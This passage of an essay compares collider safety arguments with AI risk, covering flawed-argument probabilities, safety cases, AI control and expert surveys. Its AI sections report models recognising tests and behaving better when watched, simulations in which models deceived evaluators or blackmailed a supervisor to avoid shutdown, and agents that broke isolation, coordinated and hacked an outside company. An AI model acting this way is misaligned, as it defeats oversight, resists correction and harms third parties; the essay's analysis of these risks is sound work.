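- A strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the ordinary kinds, turns every nucleus it touches into more of itself, until the whole planet has changed.
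- The collision disturbs empty space. If the vacuum is not in its lowest possible energy state, a bubble of a lower state could form and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path.

The black hole scenario was the easiest to dismiss, because gravity between the colliding particles is extremely weak. A strangelet would be dangerous only if four unlikely things were all true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, tiny pieces of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make such a piece, and the piece would have to be negatively charged, because ordinary nuclei repel a positive one.

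The reviewers also had a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, particles that cross space at enormous speed, have been colliding with planets and stars for billions of years without destroying them. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compared these collisions with those planned for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine at CERN, near Geneva. It estimated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10^31 times in the visible universe.

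The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it makes moves very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues resolved this problem for black holes in stages. Theory predicts that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once, though nobody has yet observed this. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped many such holes made by cosmic rays and survived. If it were both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would be dense enough to stop it, and they have survived too.

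The gap was harder to close for strangelets. The Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei, but a critic can suppose that strangelets form only when gold hits gold, and only at RHIC's energies or above. Jaffe and colleagues found such assumptions far-fetched and relied mainly on theory. A second analysis from 1999, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used cosmic rays that collide in open space, where some of the products would be slow. Any dangerous strangelets would drift into new stars and make them explode, so the number of supernovae limits how many there can be. The paper put the risk below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran and concluded that the collider was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", though it acknowledged that someone can always invent a hypothesis that avoids the argument.

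The physicist Adrian Kent argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that a risk of two in a billion was unacceptable, even after counting the benefits of the research. With six billion people alive, a risk of that size would amount to an average of twelve deaths a year. Kent also objected to using risk analysis to justify an experiment that physicists had already decided to carry out.

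### A correction for survivors

The observation selection effect also weakens the cosmic-ray argument. If vacuum decay regularly destroyed regions of space, people in a region it had not yet reached would still see an intact sky, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light and could not be seen before it arrived. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that the Earth's survival is compatible even with a universe in which vacuum decay typically strikes every 10,000 years.

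Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose that disasters strike a region at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that the region lasts for a time *t* is then e^(−*t*/τ), which shrinks quickly if τ is short. If disasters were frequent, nearly all observers would therefore live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. If τ were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed so late. They concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike less often than about once in a billion years.

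The RHIC report had suggested that natural events would cause any such disaster at least a thousand times more often than colliders would. On that basis, Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from colliders at no more than one in a trillion. They said their method does not cover dangers that exist only because of human technology, such as engineered diseases.

Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found an error in the short version published in *Nature*. A black hole can't swallow a planet that has not formed yet. If a danger begins only when a planet exists, early and late planets run the same risk, so the date the Earth formed is no evidence about that risk. The longer version, in which Kent is thanked for spotting loopholes, uses the date only for vacuum decay. For black holes and strangelets, it relies on the survival of other planets and very old stars, whose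 destruction would not have killed us. Kent also thought that, on cautious assumptions, the risk from colliders might be a tenth of the natural risk instead of a thousandth, which would raise the limit on the collider risk to one in ten billion.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Experts had thus published a safety argument with a hole in it, and RHIC had been running for five years before anyone filled the hole. Ord and colleagues drew a general lesson from this. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the risk if the report's reasoning is sound. The reader wants to know the risk overall. Call the catastrophe *X*, and let *A* mean that the argument is sound. Then

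P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first product is the risk calculated in the report multiplied by the chance that the report is right. The second is the risk if the report is wrong multiplied by the chance that it is wrong.

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the risk of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The first product is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

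A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals checked papers as closely as the leading ones do. They also counted about thirty steps in the 1999 strangelet analysis. Even if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far more than a risk of two in a billion.

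The formula makes extremely small probabilities hard to take literally. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. But in a talk, Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the 2008 review, put it at less than one in 10^40, which is far smaller than the chance of an error in any human argument.

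This does not show that the colliders were dangerous, just as a mistake in a proof that a bridge will stand does not usually mean that the bridge will fall. The total risk depends heavily on the risk if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows. If that risk is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls to two in a billion. Jaffe and colleagues had similarly written that the assumptions under which the cosmic-ray evidence fails do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

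A second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk of error. If each of two such arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The staged case on black holes had this strength because each stage mattered only if the one before it had failed. Ord and colleagues approved of the method but still wanted more work before the LHC started.

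They also considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that no known mechanism links pencils to the end of the world, so not dropping one is just as likely to be fatal. For a collider, by contrast, physicists had described in print how it might destroy the world.

### Why AI is harder to check

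AI researchers lack the well-tested laws and the natural experiment that the physicists had. No law predicts which goals a system will acquire from its design and training, so researchers can't compare two rates, as Konopinski and his co-authors did. They also can't observe how other planets have fared with superintelligence. They can test today's systems, but to learn about much more capable ones they must extrapolate, probably much further than Teller did before Trinity. An AI system, unlike nitrogen, may also behave differently when it is being watched.

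The flawed-argument formula also applies to estimates that are not tiny, but its effect is different. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a one in a thousand chance of a mistake changes almost nothing. The formula matters more for someone who is nearly certain of doom, because doubts about an argument move very high estimates towards the middle, as they do very low ones. Suppose an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's, if sound, makes it 99% certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. A reader who sees a one in five chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 10% in that case, should put the overall risk at about 81%.

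### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, who had helped to bound the risk from colliders twenty years earlier, asked AI companies to do a similar calculation before they released very powerful systems. His own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which he wrote with three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the technology site dev.ua, defines the Compton constant as the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence.

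The paper studies a plan in which a trusted AI system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. It treats supervision as a contest and estimates how often the weaker side would win. A company might have to repeat the process for each new system, so small risks would add up. If each attempt carried a 1% chance of losing control and the company made one every month, it would have only a 30% chance of still being in control after ten years. With one attempt a year, the chance would be 90%. Governments could therefore reduce the risk by making such attempts rarer, even if no single attempt could be made safer.

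The main objection to a Compton constant is that it is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it, and nobody has tested such a model on a superintelligence. The model may not even describe what companies do, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of supervision in production. The name is also unfortunate because it makes AI risk sound physically precise by referring to a figure that Bethe said was a misunderstanding.

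*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 also had no large trials to draw on, and NASA should have listened to them. When people have to make a decision, even if they decide to do nothing, they must rely on experts' imprecise judgments because they have nothing better. That is a good reason to listen to a warning, but an estimate of 90% is still not a measurement. The *Challenger* engineers could also examine damaged seals from earlier flights, while AI researchers have no comparable evidence from a superintelligence that almost escaped.

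Tegmark's request would be useful even if nobody trusted the resulting number. To calculate it, a company would have to write down its assumptions, which other people could then challenge. Kent found the error in Tegmark and Bostrom's argument because they had published the equation.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It need not reduce the risk to a single number. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have long had to write them. The writer begins with a main claim, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe if we release it", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with tests or analysis. An AI developer might argue that its system is too weak to do serious harm or, if it isn't, that monitoring and restrictions would prevent such harm even if the system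 tried to cause it.

The second argument comes from the field of AI control, which assumes that a system may be working against its operators and looks for safety measures that would work even then. Developers have begun to apply some of these measures to AI agents as they run. Researchers have also published a template for a safety case, an argument that the measures are good enough for a company to use a powerful system that may be misaligned. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, nobody had demonstrated such a safety case as of October 2026. The paper also objects that a company can't use control techniques to determine when automated research has become too risky to continue.

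Another objection follows from the flawed-argument formula. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one in ten chance that the case is flawed, and the risk is one in a hundred if it is. The total risk is then about one in a thousand, and the one in a million hardly affects it. In a new field with few tested theories, a one in ten chance of a flaw may be too low.

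A developer could add arguments that its system is safe, as the LHC reviewers did for the collider, but this works only if the arguments are independent. An AI system that recognises when it is being tested could hide both its abilities and its willingness to evade the monitors. The argument that the system is too weak to cause a disaster would then fail together with the argument that monitoring would stop it.

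Who writes the argument also matters. Four of the five physicists who reviewed the LHC's safety in 2008 worked at CERN, and an AI company would usually write its own safety case. Ord and colleagues recommend two teams, one to assess the risk as objectively as it can and the other to argue that the danger is real, who criticise each other's work over several rounds. Any physicist could join the argument about colliders, because the theories and the cosmic-ray data were public. To check a safety case for an AI model, the second team would need access to the model, which only the company can give.

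## What AI systems had done by late 2026 and what that shows

Nobody can yet calculate what a superintelligence would do, but we can look for early signs of one in existing AI systems. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), Mohamed El Louadi, a professor at the University of Tunis, argued that the scenarios of *AI 2027* and of Yudkowsky and Soares require sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to fix. He found no case of any of the three. A year later, all three were still missing in his strict sense, but the evidence for weaker versions had grown considerably.

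### How much AI research AI does

El Louadi wrote that experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a round or two and then levelled off, and that humans had come up with every major new design between 2023 and 2025. He supported this with two charts, neither of which proves much. One shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a known formula that converts computing power into performance. The formula has no term for AI speeding up its own development, so the line could not have shown that effect.

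The other chart compares research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were already near 100%, so they had little room to improve.

The developers' own figures from 2026 are a harder test of his claim. Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect more figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. The model's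 choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

These companies were measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26% figure. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026, but people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

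Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In a survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% said it already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes help with research, which AI plainly gives, from a reliable process in which AI produces, tests and installs successive improvements with little human direction. Small versions of that process exist. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites parts of itself, including parts that make it better at rewriting itself. But such a program does not show that AI progress in general can speed itself up.

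### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and his co-authors asked under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if people added no more researchers or computer chips. Good's intelligence explosion is not guaranteed, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Researchers measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. From past data they estimated that a 15% increase in research effort eventually makes AI training about 15% more efficient, which adds about one point to the index. So if each point also makes research 15% more productive, each gain leads to another of the same size. If each point raises productivity by more than 15%, progress accelerates by itself, and if it raises productivity by less, each gain is smaller than the one before.

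They then estimated the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff say AI has since made them four times as productive. If so, their productivity rose about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive. At 9%, a one-point gain leads to a further gain of a little over half a point, then about a third of a point, and so on until the effect dies away.

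Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also believe the effect is growing, so 9%, an average over 16 points, may understate the recent effect. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent effect would be 19% per point, already above the threshold. The calculation is therefore good evidence that progress was not feeding itself over the whole period, but weak evidence about late 2026.

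A loop that passed the threshold might also stall, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and smarter AI does not create more chips. Progress might speed up only in work that a computer can check easily, such as coding and mathematics, and not in the broader abilities that an AI would need to act in the world. For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration sooner than a broad one. A narrow one would still matter to someone who fears AI doom, because it is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer worked, so AI might improve quickly at that too.

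People close to the work disagree about where it is heading. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies said that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

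### Models that recognise a test

An AI system has strategic awareness if it understands its own situation and uses that understanding to pursue its aims. El Louadi doesn't say how to detect it. He argues that the known faults of AI models are ordinary statistical errors, and that their tendency to flatter users looks more like deference than power-seeking.

Researchers had measured one part of strategic awareness before he wrote. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. A model guessing at random would rate a test record as more test-like than a real one half the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 83% of the time, and people did so 92%.

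Models also mention, without being asked, that they seem to be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of one set of trials when Anthropic tested it in September 2025. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the activity inside the network that corresponded to this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some trials, so at least part of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

This falls well short of what *AI 2027* describes, where a system hides its goals for years. A model can recognize an artificial scenario and behave better in it without having any plan. But test results may then make the model look safer than it is. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions more alarming reports from simulations, in which models tried to deceive their evaluators or to blackmail a fictional supervisor who was about to shut them down. Those simulations show what a model will do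 in a scenario that researchers wrote, which is a reason to look at what models have done outside such scenarios.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

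According to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the agents did this "to solve a problem". METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

In another case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. According to Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

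People who fear AI doom see the Hugging Face attack as an early form of what they predicted. The agents attacked the company without being told to, because it helped with something else they were trying to do. Bostrom expected almost any goal to lead to dangerous behaviour in this way. The agents also worked together when they were supposed to be kept separate, and OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to them.

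A sceptic can accept all of that and still see an engineering failure. OpenAI had trained the agents by rewarding success and had asked them to hack, so they went too far in a direction their makers had pushed them. Their goal was to understand a test better. They left a record that investigators could read, and people stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor already saw misaligned AI as an engineering problem, and METR's account does not rule out that view.

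The breach settled one part of El Louadi's question by showing that AI systems can pursue aims their makers did not intend, together and against a real target. He also wrote that the rate of catastrophic failures was falling "by orders of magnitude year after year", but he cited no source, and the incidents of 2026 make the claim hard to believe. The misalignment was not lethal, and it is still unclear whether anyone can fix it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can catch such a fault before release, but also that OpenAI had not got rid of it two months after the attack.

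The incidents are also some evidence against the claim that developers get only one attempt, because these faults appeared while the systems were still weak. The strength of that evidence depends on how many faults remain hidden, which cannot be learned from a list of the faults people have found.

### From a broken rule to the end of humanity

An agent that breaks into a company has shown that it will ignore a limit and that it can defeat some computer security. To kill everyone, it would need a goal that people stand in the way of. It would also have to act in the physical world and keep going while governments and armies tried to stop it.

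In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, said that a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, answered that biology experiments rarely work the first time. The temperature, the order of the steps and the surroundings all have to be right, and "if one piece is out of the place, the whole thing collapses".

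Invented figures illustrate Xing's point. If a project has twenty steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole project has only a 12% chance. A system could still complete the project by repeating the steps that fail, but that takes months, materials and laboratory space, and gives people more chances to notice. Greater intelligence would reduce the number of failures, but nobody knows by how much, and Larsen and Xing disagree mostly about that.

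An AI might not have to take such access for itself. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly hand over decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. The Hugging Face agents controlled no laboratories or weapons. A system with the same faults that ran a drone fleet would be much more dangerous, even if it were no more capable. So the risk that a future incident will be catastrophic, unlike those of 2026, depends on what people connect AI to as well as on how capable it becomes.

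### What experts estimate

The record can be read both ways, so journalists often turn to surveys of experts. The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series, which began in 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes its 2023 question, which asked for the probability of AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the next round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a panel run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and mentions an older forecasting tournament.

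The two newest surveys are from autumn 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives the results on extreme risk from the October survey of 103 researchers by the technology site Cybernews. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers the other survey, by the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*.

| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Result |
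|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (history) | 2022 | Experts in a tournament | Near 3% for extinction by AI this century |
| AI Impacts (history) | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% for extinction or similar disempowerment |
| AI Impacts (history) | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers in the whole survey | Median 10%, mean 18.3% for the same |
| MIT panel | Late 2025 | 272 experts | More than 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 kinds of catastrophe, most of them far short of extinction |
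| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Over four in ten gave at least 10% to an AI catastrophe this century |
| *Svenska Dagbladet* | November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | From low to 60–80% for extinction or similar loss of control before 2050 |

The median AI Impacts answer doubled between 2023 and 2024, before nearly everything described in this section. The Cybernews result suggests a median somewhat below 10%, so the incidents of 2026 do not seem to have made researchers in general much more pessimistic. A sample of 103 is too small to show a modest change.

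Individual estimates vary very widely around the averages. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave *Svenska Dagbladet* the 60–80% estimate. Other respondents thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and some thought nobody knows enough to give a number.

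Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked and who answers. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers in 2024, and about one in ten replied. Roughly 760 people gave a figure of 10% or more, and the views of the 18,000 who never replied are unknown. The median was about 50% when an audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered almost the same question. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, some of whom are much more worried. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of methods for training AI on human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026),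 in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

The wording of survey questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way AI Impacts framed its 2023 question. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that it had asked about such outcomes in four ways and got similar answers, but all four versions raised the idea of extinction. When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 simply what worried them most, existential threat was not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents to the same survey thought AI has more benefits than risks.

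The researchers' forecasts also conflict with one another. In December 2024 they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, they said 2098. Since their answers to two such similar questions are 56 years apart, they are unlikely to have a precise figure for extinction in mind.

Campaigners sometimes simplify the result. Aaron Scher of Yudkowsky's institute told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The question also covered futures in which people survive but no longer hold power, so the figure for death alone should be lower. Even Hinton, who defended Hubinger's estimate, said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence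 Could Kill Humans*. The surveys show that a sizeable share of the field takes the danger seriously, but that opinion rests on the same limited evidence available to everyone else.

### What would change people's minds

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that it must be possible to disprove a scientific claim, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Parts of the claim about AI doom meet that standard.

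Self-improvement is the easiest to check. If each new model raised research productivity by well over 15% per index point, and progress kept speeding up while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, El Louadi would have to give up his first objection. If AI led most of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI for two or three years and the pace hardly changed, people who expect an intelligence explosion should think it much less likely. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures companies would have to publish for outsiders to tell which is happening, including how they divide research spending between people and computing power and what share of technical advances AI produces. As of September 2026, there was no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI to do research.

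The useful evidence on misalignment is whether faults become rarer as models become more capable, in situations that the models cannot tell from real use. A steady fall would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Sceptics would have much less reason to call misalignment an ordinary engineering problem if each correction failed on the next, stronger model, or if researchers examining a network's inner workings found that a model was deliberately hiding its aims. The most serious sign would be a system that kept itself running for weeks after its operators had tried to shut it down, using computers and money it had obtained for itself.

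The last step of the argument is harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if somebody used present methods to build a superintelligence that had a real chance to take control and did not, but they want governments to forbid building one. Until one is built, only evidence about the earlier steps could make them less confident, for example if researchers learned to choose a model's goals and to confirm that it kept them as it grew more capable.

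## What talk of apocalypse does to public opinion and policy

Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, so people who want to prevent a disaster have to persuade others without proof. Some philosophers recommend frightening people. Critics answer that frightened people may give up, or may neglect harm that AI is already doing. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of this dispute, and events in 2023 and 2026 give some evidence of how governments respond.

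### A duty to be afraid

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–93), a friend and fellow student of Anders, made the case for fear in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that the effects of modern technology reach further than anyone can predict. In response he proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people find out what they value by imagining its loss. His reason was that people recognise an evil more easily than they define a good.

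Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, describes two duties that Jonas set out. The first is to imagine distant harm, using the best available science. The second is to let oneself be moved by it, which takes practice because the victims are not yet born. Jonas also held that decisions should give more weight to a forecast of doom than to a forecast of bliss. He based this rule on an axiom, for which he offered no proof, that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

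Applied to AI, the rule favours Yudkowsky over Kurzweil without requiring anyone to agree on a probability first. But it doesn't help when two forecasts of doom conflict. Some people at Anthropic believe that if they stop, somebody more careless will build the same system. On this view, both stopping and continuing could end in extinction, so somebody still has to judge which is more likely to, and the rule was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

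Most critics have objected to Jonas's politics instead. He wrote that it might take a benign tyranny to curb people's habits, perhaps with the help of what Plato called a noble lie. Marianna Gensabella Furnari calls the lie self-contradictory, because responsibility has to come from freedom. Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as further warnings, meant to scare readers into changing willingly while they still can. On this reading Jonas didn't want a tyrant, but readers can't be sure which of his other alarming statements he believed.

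### Why a successful warning looks false

A summary of Jonas's *The Heuristics of Fear* compares him to a "Cassandra in reverse". In Greek myth, Cassandra foresaw disasters correctly, but nobody believed her. Jonas hoped people would believe him and act, so that his predictions would turn out wrong.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built a theory on this hope and called it enlightened doomsaying. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he retells a parable by Anders in which Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously. Noah dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that many people have died, and that they themselves are the dead. When they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build the ark, "so that it may become false".

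Dupuy thinks that people often fail to act on a danger because they can't believe what they already know, and that more research will not help them. Noah gets through to the crowd by speaking of the flood as a settled fact. The paradox is that a doomsayer has to present the disaster as certain in order to prevent it, and if he succeeds, his prediction turns out to be wrong. According to Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox*, Dupuy named the problem after both Jonas and the biblical prophet Jonah, who told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days. Jonah was furious when they repented and God spared them.

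This means that nobody thanks the person who gave the warning if the disaster comes, some people blame him for it, and people laugh at him if it doesn't come. Dupuy quotes Jonas's defence of such "alarmists", that "to have been wrong may have been their merit".

An ordinary warning avoids the paradox. When a radio announcer predicts a jam on the motorway, drivers take other roads and the jam never forms. The forecast was still correct, because it described what would happen if nobody listened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a warning of this kind. Dupuy doubts that such warnings are vivid enough to move anyone, and asks people to see the catastrophe as both fated and avoidable, as an audience sees the downfall of Oedipus. He admits that a doomsayer who makes the disaster seem too real may lose sight of the aim of preventing it. In *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a favourable review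 of Dupuy's book on the subject, Childs suggests that the approach could break the paralysis over climate change. That is a psychological claim, which philosophers can't settle by argument.

### What people who expect the end want done

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, published in 2026, the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan report surveys of people in the United States and Canada. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, registered their hypotheses and planned analysis, and then gave the questionnaire to 1,409 American adults. Nearly a third of the Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime.

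That share may not hold for the whole country, because the team recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion to compare them, and the mix may not match the population's. The share is also harder to interpret because people mean different things by the end of the world. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the destruction of the planet.

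The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief:

- How soon the end will come.
- Whether humans will cause it.
- Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it.
- How much influence the person has over it.
- Whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

Each American then read about one kind of global risk, chosen at random from economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks, the last of which included AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much harm from it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, gives the examples of martial law and spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem.

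People who thought the end was near, and people who thought humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, they also supported more extreme action, while people who expected a divine cause were less supportive of such action. Evangelicals and Muslims scored highest on divine causes and tended to expect something good to follow. But most participants in every group thought humans would play some part, so many people believe in both divine and human causes.

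The researchers were puzzled that people who welcomed the end gave more support to extreme action, even though they also tolerated more risk, as one might expect. Billet suggested to DW that people can bear frightening threats if they believe they have a role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. This could explain why they tolerate risk, but not why they would support extreme action to prevent the threats.

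The study found a correlation between feeling that the end was close and wanting to act, which is consistent with Jonas and Dupuy's view but doesn't show that one caused the other. Someone may support drastic action on AI because she thinks the end is near, or she may think the end is near because AI already alarmed her. A gloomy temperament could also produce both attitudes. Billet's team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, which makes some of these other explanations less likely but doesn't establish which belief came first. The survey therefore can't show that telling a calm person the end is near would lead her to support drastic action.

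It also provides little evidence about AI in particular. If the five groups were equal in size, about 280 people read about technological risks, and AI was only one of those risks. Support for extreme action is also not the same as support for useful action. Martial law would not make an AI system safer, and Jonas's critics were worried about a public that wants it in a crisis.

### Headlines about extinction

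Experiments can show whether warnings of apocalypse change people's opinions, because the researchers decide who hears the warning. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments to test whether talk of AI doom distracts people from present harms. They recruited 10,800 people through the online survey platform Prolific, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

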